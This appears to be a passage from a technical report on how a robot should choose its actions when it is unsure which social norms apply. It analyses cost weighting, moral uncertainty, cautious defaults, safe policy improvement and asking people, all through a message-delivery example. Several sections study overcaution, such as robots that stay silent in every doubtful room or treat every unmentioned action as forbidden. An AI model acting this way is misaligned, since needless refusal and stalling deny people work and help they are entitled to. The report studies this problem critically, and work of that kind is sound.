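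One result from Komatsu and colleagues is more relevant to the door example. Participants who had said that acting was permissible, and then learned that the agent did not act, blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human. Speaking is permissible during a break, so people may also blame a robot more than a human for failing to deliver a message then. But in the dilemma the miners' lives are at stake and someone dies either way, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would react to a late message.

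Evidence about lesser offences is thinner. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a live experiment in which a robot, Robovie, lied to college students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. Most held it accountable, though less so than a person, and many became visibly upset. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* reports that people unfamiliar with a dilemma blamed a robot more when it expressed uncertainty than when it sounded certain, so a robot may not avoid blame by announcing its doubts.

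Who is harmed matters as well as how many, so a cost based only on the number of people harmed would be incomplete. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, found that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident.

Blame would be a poor measure of a violation's cost even if the measurements were stable. Komatsu and colleagues explain that blame depends on whether the agent broke the norm intentionally, whether it could have avoided doing so, and what its reasons were. People may excuse a robot that honestly mistook an exam for a break, but the candidates still lose their concentration. The experiments do, however, give designers a reason to set the cost of silence above zero.

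### How precise the numbers must be

In the silent room, the odds are nine to one in favour of a break, so silence is the better choice only if the exam mistake is more than nine times as bad as the break mistake. If the break mistake is rated 4, the designers' figure of 50 for the exam mistake could fall by nearly 28%, to the limit of 36, without changing the choice. If they are sure of the 50 but not of the 4, silence remains the better choice as long as the figure for withholding the message during a break is below about 5.6.

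How bad the exam mistake must be to justify silence depends on how strongly the robot believes an exam is under way. At a belief of 0.02, before the robot looks in, the exam mistake would have to be more than 49 times as bad as the other mistake. At 0.98, with an exam on the timetable, it would only have to be more than a forty-ninth as bad. Designers who can't agree whether the ratio is 12 or 40 would still agree on what the robot should do in the silent room, so they could leave the ratio unsettled.

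A wrong estimate also does little damage when the true cost is close to the limit. Suppose interrupting an exam really costs 30, but the designers entered 50. The robot stays silent at an expected cost of 3.6, which is 0.6 more than the expected cost of speaking. If the true cost is 500 and the designers entered 30, the robot speaks at an expected cost of 50, which is 46.4 more than the expected cost of staying silent. Avoiding a gross underestimate is therefore more important than getting the second digit right. Designers who find 30 and 500 equally plausible should enter the average, 265, which keeps the robot silent.

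### Costs from different norm sets

These calculations assume that the 50 and the 4 are in the same units. Suppose instead that the examinations office wrote the costs for exams and the student union wrote those for breaks. The office put speaking at 50 and entering the room at 10, but on a scale half as large it would have written 25 and 5. In a room that certainly holds an exam, both lists lead to the same choices, because speaking is five times as bad as entering on each. In the silent room, the choices differ. With the second list, speaking has an expected cost of 0.10 × 25 = 2.5, which is less than 3.6, so the robot speaks. We can't tell which list is right by watching people choose among actions in exams.

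Philosophers face this problem with moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a theory's ranking of options, even if it covers gambles, doesn't determine the unit in which the theory measures value. They compare utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years of life, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. The gain is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so if both theories are taken to value it equally, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones, so the exchange rate depends on which case is used to set it.

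The college is in a better position, because its exams and breaks belong to the same community. Its staff can say directly that interrupting an exam is much worse than delaying a message. MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject the view that theories can never be compared. They think the comparison is obvious when two theories differ on only one issue.

### Putting them on one scale

When two norm sets share a norm, designers can use it as a common reference point for costs. Suppose both sets forbid scratching a desk and blocking the aisle. The examiners assign each violation a cost of 10 during an exam, while the student union assigns 10 to the scratch and 2 to the blocked aisle during a break. If the designers match the sets at the scratch, the costs stay as they are. If they match them at the aisle, they multiply every break cost by five. Withholding the message during a break then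 costs 20, so silence has an expected cost of 18 and the robot speaks. The scratch is the better reference because it does the same damage in either context, while a blocked aisle is worse during an exam.

A unit that looks natural may still let one side dominate the comparison. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compared the view that total happiness matters with the view that average happiness does, treating one unit of each as equal. An agent would then favor a policy that raised the population from 6 to 24 billion and halved average happiness, unless it was more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. Weighing a robot's mistakes by the number of people disturbed carries a similar risk, since disturbing a full lecture hall could outweigh almost anything that one recipient needed to hear.

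Another approach rescales each norm set so that none has more influence than its probability warrants. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options under all theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad. For the robot at the door, speaking during an exam and staying silent during a break would each cost 1. The robot would speak, because the expected cost is 0.10 for speaking and 0.90 for staying silent.

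MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of an option's value from the mean. In their example against Lockhart's method, a woman is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion people in agony, and gives a 1% chance to one that forbids all lies. Lockhart's method treats a lie as equal in badness to that outcome, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if the 1% shrinks to 0.000001%. Equalising the variance reduces the second theory's weight, because that theory puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other. They also argue geometrically that a theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice, and that the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from valuing them equally.

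With only two options, however, equalising the variance has the same effect as equalising the range. Under either method, the robot follows the most likely context and speaks. The result also depends on how designers count options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Giving each option a size, and dividing that size when the option is split, solves the problem, but someone has to choose the sizes. MacAskill and colleagues recommend their method only for theories that can't be compared. Using it for exams and breaks would mean ignoring the fact that the exam mistake is worse.

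Voting discards even more information. Under the Borda rule, an option's score from each norm set is the number of options below it minus the number above it, and the robot weights these scores by its belief in each norm set. At the door, speech scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and silence scores −0.80, however serious the exam is. Removing a losing option can also change the winner. In the book's example, a manager has 30% belief in a view that ranks three applicants A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. C wins, but if A withdraws, B beats C. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the rule seems to turn mere rankings into quantities.

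Gustafsson argues more generally, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that methods that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series by the standards of every theory under consideration. Suppose a robot is unsure which of two rulebooks is in force. On Monday it thinks the first is likelier, and obeying that book saves 1 by the first book's costs but loses 10 by the second's. On Tuesday new evidence makes the second book likelier, and obeying it saves 1 by the second book's costs but loses 10 by the first's. If the robot follows the likelier book each day, it ends up 9 worse off by both books' costs than if it had done the opposite.

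The remaining proposal needs no common unit because it gives some aims strict priority over others. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first and avoiding side effects second, but they allow some slack, which is the amount of expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, they plan the task with every action available, plan it again without the harmful ones, and take the difference in expected reward. At the door, the robot loses 3.6 in expected delivery value by staying silent, so it speaks if the slack is below 3.6. With a slack of 4, it would stay silent even if the chance of an exam were one in a million. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner will use all its slack for a minimal reduction in side effects, and they intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

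For a grave norm, designers might reverse the order and rank the norm above the task. The robot would then stay silent whenever there was any chance of an exam. Even when it hears conversation, the probability of an exam is still about 0.0005, so it would never speak its message.

### Improbable but enormous costs

Giving a norm strict priority amounts to giving its violation an infinite cost. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but if he gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, minimizing expected cost rules out the lie. The same would be true at any probability above zero. If he also gives some probability to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, both options have infinite expected cost and the calculation can't rank them.

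Large finite numbers cause similar trouble. Suppose the designers add a probability of 0.0001 that a sudden voice in the room will cause a fatal accident, at a cost of 100,000. This adds 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 to the expected cost of speaking, more than any other term in the example. Speaking now has an expected cost of 15, against 3.6 for silence. Even if the robot were certain of a break, speaking would cost 10 and silence only 4, so its evidence about the room no longer affects its choice.

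The designers might then notice that the message could prevent a fatal accident. If the probability that it does is 0.0002, silence has an expected cost of 23.6 and the robot speaks after all. The decision depends on whether one tiny probability is larger than another, and engineers can hardly check either. They would need about 30,000 spoken messages without an accident to be 95% sure that the accident rate was below one in 10,000.

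A cap on costs would make the robot respond to its context again. With a cap of 1,000, the accident adds only 0.1 to the cost of speaking, so the robot again stays silent at a belief of 0.10 and speaks when it is sure of a break. But the cap works badly when a disaster is fairly likely. The robot would accept a 10% chance of a fatal accident, an expected cost of 100, to avoid interrupting three exams at a cost of 150. It would also treat one death and ten deaths alike. MacAskill and colleagues warn that limits on value make decisions depend oddly on the past and produce bizarre advice near the limit. For example, if the cap covered a robot's total damage for the day, a robot that had already done a lot of harm would have almost no reason to avoid more.

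A robot that ignores all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in 1,000, can miss dangers whose combined probability is well above it, although nobody can estimate such small probabilities well anyway. For example, it would ignore a hundred separate dangers that each have a probability of one in 10,000, even though the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 100. Small risks also add up over repeated visits. At 196 silent rooms per 1,000 visits, a fleet of robots would meet 10,000 silent rooms in about 51,000 visits. If the robots spoke in all of them, the designers should expect about one fatal accident.

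MacAskill and colleagues reply that doubt about ordinary facts raises the same difficulty, and that decision theory has no fully satisfactory solution. They reject giving extreme theories a probability of zero, because evidence for those theories is conceivable. Designers can at least require evidence for any enormous cost they enter and look for such costs under both options. Physical dangers probably belong in a separate safety system, where engineers can assess the risk for the whole fleet instead of one doorway at a time.

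### Whose costs count

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' model, the penalty for a side effect depends on the user's tolerance, which is reasonable if the rug belongs to the user. At the door, however, the sender wants the message delivered, the candidates would suffer the interruption, and the college is responsible for the exam. A sender who assigns a cost of 8 to a late message and 10 to an interrupted exam would want the robot to speak, since the expected cost is 7.2 for silence and 1 for speech. A robot that learned its costs only from its owner would impose the owner's preference on the candidates.

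Adding up everyone's costs takes the candidates into account, but it requires a common scale across people as well as across norm sets. It also rewards exaggeration. MacAskill and colleagues can dismiss tactical voting because moral theories are not agents and can't misreport their rankings, but people can misreport their costs. If a sender claims that a late message costs 40, the expected cost of silence rises to 36, so the robot speaks.

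Rescaling makes more sense between people than between an exam and a break because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, as MacAskill and colleagues remark. The college could give every party 100 points to divide among the possible mistakes, so that nobody would gain by inflating all their numbers. But a sender with little to lose would have as much influence as a candidate whose degree depended on the exam.

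It might work better for the college to set a minimum cost for breaking its norms and a maximum cost for a failed delivery, and let owners choose within those limits. With a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 5, the robot would stay silent at a belief of 0.10 whatever its owner entered. How well this protects the candidates depends on how well the college represents them. On a public pavement, no similar institution sets limits on owners on behalf of passers-by, so the law would probably have to set the minimum.

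## Falling back on cautious norms

When a robot cannot tell which norms apply, it needs a cautious default, a behaviour to fall back on. People use the phrase for at least four different rules:

- Do nothing until the doubt clears.
- Obey every prohibition that might apply.
- Choose an action that is tolerable in every likely context.
- Return to a routine that people already accept.

These rules can lead to different actions. At the door, a robot that does nothing or obeys every possible prohibition stays silent. A robot that returns to its routine may well speak, because 98% of its past visits fell during breaks and it has delivered most of its messages aloud. A robot that looks for a tolerable action needs more options than speech and silence.

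### Showing the message as text

Suppose the robot has a screen and can show the recipient the message as text. During a break, this has a penalty of 1 because the recipient may take a while to notice the message. During an exam, the penalty is 2 because the lit screen distracts a few candidates.

| | Exam | Break | Expected cost at a belief of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
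| Show text | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

A robot that knew its context would never choose text, since silence is better in an exam and speech is better in a break. Text has the lowest expected cost here because it does little harm in either context. If the robot assigns probability b to an exam, the expected cost of text is 1 + b. This is lower than the expected cost of speech when b is above 1/49 (about 0.0204), and lower than that of silence when b is below 0.6. Before the robot looks in, b is 0.02, and speech and text are nearly tied at 1 and 1.02. When the timetable shows an exam and b is 0.98, silence has an expected cost of 0.08 and text 1.98, so the robot should stay silent.

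The extra option also makes precise numbers less important. If the robot knows only that the probability of an exam is between 0.05 and 0.20, the expected loss is at most 1.20 for text, but at least 2.5 for speech and 3.2 for silence. The designers' figure of 50 for interrupting an exam could fall to 11 before speech became the better choice. Minimax regret also favours text, because its largest regret is 2, compared with 4 for silence and 50 for speech.

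To apply the rule of choosing a tolerable action, designers must decide how large a loss they will tolerate and how probable a context must be to count as likely. If they tolerate losses up to 3 and ignore contexts with a probability below 5%, only text qualifies. If they tolerate losses up to 5, silence also qualifies, and they need a way to choose between the two. If they tolerate losses only up to 1, nothing qualifies.

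### When doing nothing is risky

The 5% cut-off can be dangerous. Suppose the robot passes a common room and sees a person lying still on the floor. Students often rest there, so the robot assigns only a 2% probability to the person having collapsed. Leaving a collapsed person alone does 1,000 units of harm, while speaking to a resting person to check on them does 5. Leaving a resting person alone or checking on a collapsed one does no harm.

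Leave: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

Check: 0.98 × 5 = 4.9

The robot should check, as it should whenever the probability of a collapse is above 5/1,005, or about one in 200. If it ignored every context with a probability below 5%, it would leave the person on the floor. Designers could lower the cut-off for contexts with grave costs, but they would then be weighing probability against cost, as the expected-cost rule already does. The previous section's warning against letting tiny probabilities of enormous costs decide everything does not apply to a probability of 2%, which engineers could verify by following up a few hundred such cases.

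A robot that does nothing can still break an obligation, such as helping someone who has collapsed. Doing nothing seems cautious because it breaks few prohibitions.

"Do nothing" is an incomplete instruction for a robot, because it could mean keeping quiet, stopping its motors or leaving the room. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire alarm blocks the exit. Designers therefore have to choose a specific state for the robot to enter and check it against the norms of each context the robot might be in.

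### Treating every unknown as forbidden

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) formalizes the rule of obeying every possible prohibition. It describes the world by features, such as the robot's position, the state of a door and the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot knows it may change the free features and must never change the locked ones. It has no instructions about the rest, which are called unknown features. The user considers each of these either free or locked, but the robot doesn't know which, so it treats them all as locked.

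The robot then looks for the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints. For each state s and action a, the program solves for x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes that action in that state, with a discount factor γ that gives later times less weight.

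Maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions, subject to:

1. Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′
2. x(s, a) = 0, for every action in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

Here r is the reward, T is the probability that an action leads to state s′, and δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 for the others. The left-hand sum in the first constraint covers the actions a′ available in s′. The constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it arrives or starts there. The second constraint keeps the robot out of forbidden states.

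Suppose a step across a clean carpet can leave it dirty. The second constraint sets x to zero in every state with a dirty carpet. The first constraint then forces x to zero for the step, because the step can lead to such a state. This happens even if the chance of dirtying the carpet is one in a thousand. The program therefore treats any change to an unknown feature as if its violation cost were infinite.

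Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet. Two other routes lead through an open door, past a box that the robot must push aside, and through a closed door that it must open. A fourth goes around the boxes but still requires opening the closed door. The robot knows that it may change its own position and the switch, but it doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, boxes or doors. It is therefore not allowed to take any of the four routes, and the switch stays on.

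If the user now permits the robot to open the closed door, it can take the fourth route, which is the slowest. The user, who knows the boxes hold nothing fragile, may be puzzled to see the robot walk around them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a safe plan may not exist, and that one that does may be needlessly inefficient. In their simulations, they kept two edges of the grid free of carpets so that the robot always had at least one safe route. Their robot improves on its safe plan by asking the user about a few features, which it chooses to limit its worst-case regret.

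The rule becomes less restrictive if the robot describes features in more detail. For example, it may be allowed to open a door if it closes the door again before it finishes. Zhang and colleagues call such features revertible. At the exam, the robot's screen is revertible because the robot can blank it, but the quiet of the room isn't, because the candidates will already have heard anything the robot says.

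But if nobody has told the robot whether it may light up a screen, or light one up and then blank it, the rule forbids text as well as speech. The rule treats a cost of 2 the same as a cost of 50.

### When no action satisfies every possible norm

If a robot obeys every prohibition that might apply, adding contexts to make it better informed also leaves it fewer permitted actions. In the detection experiment described earlier, most people accepted walking but not talking in the library, and talking but not walking in the boardroom. A robot that could be in either room would have to avoid both. Suppose each context forbids one action in ten, independently of the others. With 20 possible contexts, about 12% of actions remain (0.9²⁰), and with 50, about 0.5%.

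Obligations can leave it with no acceptable action at all. The person on the floor supplies two possible norms:

O_collapsed check

F_resting check

In either context, the robot can satisfy the norm that applies. But no action satisfies both norms, because one requires the robot to check on the person and the other forbids it.

The same thing can happen with any number of contexts. Let A(c) be the set of actions that break no norm in context c. To obey every norm that might apply, a robot has to choose from the intersection of these sets, which may be empty even when each set has many members. At the door, the intersection still contains silence, since no norm for breaks requires the robot to speak. It would be empty if the college required the robot to announce its messages during breaks.

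Unlike an ordinary conflict of norms, this deadlock would disappear if the robot knew its context. Until then, the robot has to risk breaking one of the norms, and the sensible choice is the action with the lower expected violation cost, 4.9 rather than 20. Designers could instead have it obey every prohibition that might apply and ignore obligations that only might apply. It would then usually find an acceptable action, but here it would leave the person on the floor.

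### Permitted unless forbidden, or forbidden unless permitted

A robot also has to deal with actions that none of its norms mention. It can assume that an action is permitted unless a norm forbids it, or forbidden unless a norm permits it. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), Gaus and Nichols call these assumptions natural liberty and residual prohibition. They point out that someone who wants only to conform to an incomplete set of rules could not choose an action without some such assumption. The linear program applies residual prohibition to unknown features.

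Gaus and Nichols ran a series of experiments on how people come to assume that an action no rule mentions is permitted, or that it is forbidden. They taught participants a few rules and then asked about a case the rules did not cover, such as whether squeaky mice may enter a green barn. Participants who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that the action was permitted, while those who had learned permissions tended to infer that it was forbidden.

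The evidence for the second tendency is less consistent. In the first two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, only the answers of people taught prohibitions differed significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 participants, the two groups differed sharply. A third group, which learned both kinds of rule, answered more like the people taught prohibitions, which suggests some bias towards natural liberty.

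The explanation may be that learners expect a teacher to choose helpful examples. Several participants reasoned that if the barn were off limits, a rule would have mentioned it. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the barn is off limits, and thinks that a teacher who lists prohibitions would include this one 80% of the time. If the teacher doesn't mention it, the probability falls to

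0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

A robot could read notices this way. A silent screen is probably acceptable if the notice on an exam room door reads "no talking, no phones", but probably not if it reads "pencils and water allowed". The inference depends on the writer having thought of screens, and few people who write exam notices have delivery robots in mind. If a writer who wanted to ban screens would mention them only 10% of the time, their absence from a list of prohibitions lowers the probability of a ban only from 0.5 to 0.47.

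*Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports the same pattern in further experiments, except that people were less inclined to infer that they were allowed to do something if it could be harmful. A robot could produce a similar effect by switching thresholds. A 17% chance of a ban is low enough to proceed if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, but too high for speaking at the door, where the threshold is 7.4%. The experiments don't show that people make this calculation.

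Natural liberty works badly when the important rules are unwritten. Gaus and Nichols recall a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told his bowler to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman could not hit a six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but the uproar eventually involved Australia's prime minister. A robot that knew only the written rules of a college could likewise cause offence by doing something those rules permit.

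Gaus and Nichols nevertheless favour natural liberty for human societies, because new circumstances constantly arise and people can explore them without first getting permission. They discuss an objection from the philosophers Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo, who worry that the presumption of liberty is itself exempt from justification. The argument from exploration is weaker for robots, because a person who tries something new usually bears some of the consequences, whereas a robot's experiments mostly affect bystanders. For robots, it seems more reasonable to assume that actions are permitted if they do little harm and are easy to undo, and prohibited otherwise.

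### Returning to a known routine

A routine that people have accepted in the past is a natural starting point. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied how to improve on one without the risk of making things worse. Their example is a company or hospital that has data from its current policy and a model that predicts some situations better than others. The aim is to use a new policy where it offers a reliable improvement and keep the current one elsewhere. If π_B is the current policy and ρ(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under a possible model ξ, they look for

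max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

The current policy scores zero on this measure, so the solution never does worse than the current policy under any model on the list.

The measure compares both policies under the same model. Suppose a robot's usual route takes 8 minutes plus a lift ride of 1 to 6 minutes, and a new route takes 5 minutes plus the same ride. A common test compares the new route at its worst, 11 minutes, with the usual one at its best, 9 minutes, and rejects the new route. Petrik and colleagues would accept it, because it saves 3 minutes however long the lift takes.

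Finding the best policy by this measure is computationally hard in general. A practical approximation is to assume that the model predicts the current policy's effects exactly, which is reasonable if most of the data come from following that policy.

This approach may do no better than the robot's routine. At the door, we can treat the exam and the break as two possible models. If the robot's routine is to speak, switching to text would reduce the loss by 48 in an exam but increase it by 1 in a break. Because an improvement isn't guaranteed, the robot keeps speaking, with an expected loss of 5 rather than the 1.1 it would have with text. If its routine is silence, it stays silent, because text would be 2 worse in an exam. A routine is a cautious default only if people have accepted it in every context the robot might now be in.

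A robot with several acceptable routines can also combine them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each safe demonstration by its expected totals of certain features, such as how long a car spends too close to another. It assumes that each rule limits a weighted sum of these totals. If all the demonstrations stay within the limits, so does any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs, and the robot may choose any such policy. The demonstrators can have different goals, so a car that has seen safe left and right turns may be able to work out how to drive straight ahead safely.

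Suppose one safe ten-minute visit consists of 2 minutes in the aisle and 8 in the corridor, and another consists of 6 minutes in the doorway and 4 in the corridor. A robot that alternates between the two spends an average of 1 minute in the aisle, 3 in the doorway and 6 in the corridor, which is also safe. But the demonstrations do not establish that even waiting outside in the corridor for all 10 minutes is acceptable. There might be a limit of 8 minutes there because other people need to get past.

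Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe. The guarantee holds only if every demonstration was safe under the same rules, so it fails if the robot records a demonstration under the wrong context.

### Why an always-safe learner may never improve

A robot that only repeats accepted behaviour may never discover what else it could do. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies when a learner can improve while, with high probability, obeying an unknown rule in every round. The learner starts with some actions it knows are safe. After each round, it learns the loss each action would have caused and gets a noisy measurement of how close its own action came to breaking the rule.

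The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit its measurements so far. It chooses only actions that are safe under all of them. If a measurement eliminates some of the stricter rules, more actions can be permitted.

In one of their examples, the set of actions known to be safe never grows. Each action is a list of numbers a, and the rule requires f · a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The learner knows only that a = 0 is safe. Since f · 0 = 0 whatever f is, taking this action provides no information about the rule, so the learner has to choose zero again in every later round.

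Sridharan and Yoo prove a more general result. Suppose a learner knows exactly how the rule applies to a set of safe actions, but any action outside the set might still be forbidden. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse than the best permitted action by at least c*. Then over T rounds, any learner guaranteed to obey the rule loses at least c*T compared with always taking the best permitted action, so its average loss per round never drops below c*, however long it practices.

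Silence at the door has the same drawback, because staying silent gives the robot no evidence about whether it could have spoken. If silence were the only action it knew to be safe, and it had no other source of information, it would lose 4 in every break. Over 980 breaks it would lose 3,920 without learning whether speech was permitted. With another source of information, such as a timetable, other people's behaviour or an answer to a question, it could still learn that speech is permitted.

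A robot can learn safely when the results of known actions help it predict the results of untried ones. Suppose a rule limits disturbance to 1 unit, disturbance is proportional to volume, and the robot knows that each unit of volume causes at most 1 unit of disturbance. It can safely begin at volume 1. If it repeatedly measures a disturbance of 0.2 there, it can conclude that any volume up to 5 is safe.

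Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm for linear rules like this one, with linear losses. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. This regret bound weakens as the initial range of safe actions shrinks.

Many norms are not proportional in this way. Normal speech may be forbidden even where nobody objects to a whisper, and an invigilator may object to any speech at all. Sridharan and Yoo show that learning becomes much easier if the learner only has to keep violations low on average. That standard might be acceptable for a robot that sometimes blocks an aisle for a few seconds, but in an exam the robot's early mistakes would harm the candidates.

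### How much caution to build in

A very cautious robot can do more harm than a reckless one. The table uses the harms of speech, silence and text to compare five policies over the same 1,000 visits as before, 20 of them during exams.

| Policy | Total cost over 1,000 visits |
|---|---|
| Always stay silent | 3,920 |
| Always show text | 1,020 |
| Always speak | 1,000 |
| Stay silent in silent rooms, speak in others | 726 |
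| Show text in silent rooms, speak in others | 236 |

Always staying silent incurs almost four times the penalty of always speaking, although it never interrupts an exam. Text is a good default in silent rooms, but using it on every visit is slightly worse than always speaking. Most of the benefit of caution comes from limiting it to rooms where the robot is in real doubt.

Designers also have to decide whether experience may change a cautious rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed prohibitions with rules that an agent can revise. In its model, many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each round, people reward one of the two choices, and only the copies that made that choice survive and reproduce.

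A learning agent starts as if it had already seen β rounds in which people rewarded obeying the rule and one round that counted against it. After n real rounds that all favour the rule, the agent breaks it with probability 1/(1 + β + n). A larger β therefore makes the agent more cautious from the start and slower to change. A fixed prohibition corresponds to an infinite β.

| Strength of the rule | Expected violations in 139 rounds if the rule is always right | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives 139 rounds if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
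|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.52 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Fixed prohibition | 0 | 0.001 |

The violation counts are for a single copy. The fixed prohibition never leads to a violation, but it eliminates the whole group the first time people reward doing the task instead. A learner with a β of 10,000 does almost as badly, because it would need thousands of rounds to change its behaviour. Brennan and colleagues conclude that prohibitions should be specific to a situation, and that they make most sense where violations are very harmful and designers are confident in the rule.

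Brennan and colleagues' figures exaggerate the danger of caution for most robots. A college would not scrap every delivery robot because one failed to deliver a message. When the researchers let some of the overcautious copies survive, strict obedience can be the best policy as long as the agent's estimate of how often the rule is wrong stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, the agent should start to make exceptions. A robot could treat a doubtful prohibition in the same way.

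A fixed ban on speaking during exams is easy to defend, but the robot can apply it only when it recognises an exam. If engineers instead ban speech in every silent room, the ban will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. Each time it is unnecessary, the loss is 4 if the robot withholds the message and 1 if it can show the message on a screen.

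## Asking a person which norms apply

A robot that is unsure whether a room holds an exam can also ask someone. But people tire of questions, and asking one aloud during an exam disturbs it as much as a message would. The robot needs to estimate how much a reply would help before it asks.

### What an answer is worth

The value of an answer is how much a reply lowers the expected cost, before we subtract the cost of asking:

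value = min_a Σ_c b(c) L(a, c) − Σ_r P(r) min_a Σ_c P(c | r) L(a, c)

Here b(c) is the probability the robot assigns to context c, L(a, c) is the loss from action a in that context, and r is a possible reply. The first term is the expected loss of the best action without a reply. The second is the average loss if the robot hears the reply and then picks the best action.

In the silent room, a robot that can only speak or stay silent does best by staying silent, at an expected cost of 3.6. If it first asks someone who is always right, it will speak in every break and stay silent in every exam. Both actions have zero cost, so the answer lowers the expected cost by 3.6.

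Suppose instead that the person is wrong 10% of the time in either context. Then 9% of silent rooms are exams that the person calls exams, and another 9% are breaks that the person calls exams, so the reply "exam" raises the robot's belief that it is in an exam only to 0.50. The robot stays silent, and doing so during the breaks adds 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 to the expected loss. The reply "break" lowers the belief to 0.012, so the robot speaks. It then interrupts an exam in 1% of silent rooms, which adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. The expected loss is 0.86, compared with 3.6 without asking, so the answer is worth 3.6 − 0.86 = 2.74.

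A robot that can show its message as text has less to gain, because its expected cost without asking is only 1.1.

| Options | Person always right | Person wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speak or stay silent | 3.6 | 2.74 |
| Speak, stay silent or show text | 1.1 | 0.33 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the robot without a screen should ask even a person who is wrong 10% of the time. The robot with a screen gains 0.1 by asking a person who is never wrong but loses 0.67 by asking one who is wrong 10% of the time. It breaks even when the person is wrong about 1.2% of the time, so a good fallback removes most of the reason to ask.

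For the robot without a screen, a perfect answer is worth the most, 3.7, when the robot's belief is at the switching threshold of 0.074. The answer is worth only 2 at a belief of 0.50, even though the robot is most unsure of the context there, and 0.08 once the timetable has raised the belief to 0.98.

A second opinion may be worth nothing because neither answer would change what the robot does. Suppose one person who errs 10% of the time has said "exam", and the robot without a screen considers asking another who is just as reliable. The robot would stay silent after a second "exam", and a "break" would only return its belief to 0.10, where silence is still the better choice. If the first reply was "break", a second opinion is worth about 0.15, which is far less than the robot loses by asking a question.

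These figures hold only if the robot acts on the person's answer. The models in the NormAct benchmark often broke norms stated in their instructions, so a correct answer may help less in practice.

### Choosing what to ask about

Unlike the robot at the door, which has one main question, a robot planning a route through an unfamiliar building may have dozens, and nobody will answer them all. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats every unknown feature as forbidden, but it can interrupt its user once to ask about at most k features.

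Their algorithm first discards irrelevant features. A feature is relevant if the best plan would change it under some combination of permissions. On the grid with the switch, the relevant features are the carpet, a closed door and two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best plan changes them. To find the relevant features, the algorithm plans as if the user permitted everything and records what the plan changes. It then forbids those features in different combinations, plans again, and repeats this until no new features appear. In the worst case the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't add to it. In the example, the algorithm could skip 11 of the 16 combinations because earlier plans already covered them.

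The robot then looks for the question with the smallest maximum regret. For each possible question q, it imagines an adversary who chooses the user's permissions to make q look as bad as possible compared with the best alternative question. Zhang and colleagues show that this comes down to

MR(q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(best safe plan after asking q)]

where V is the value of a plan, and π′ ranges over the candidate plans that change at most k of the unknown features. The adversary permits only the features that π′ changes.

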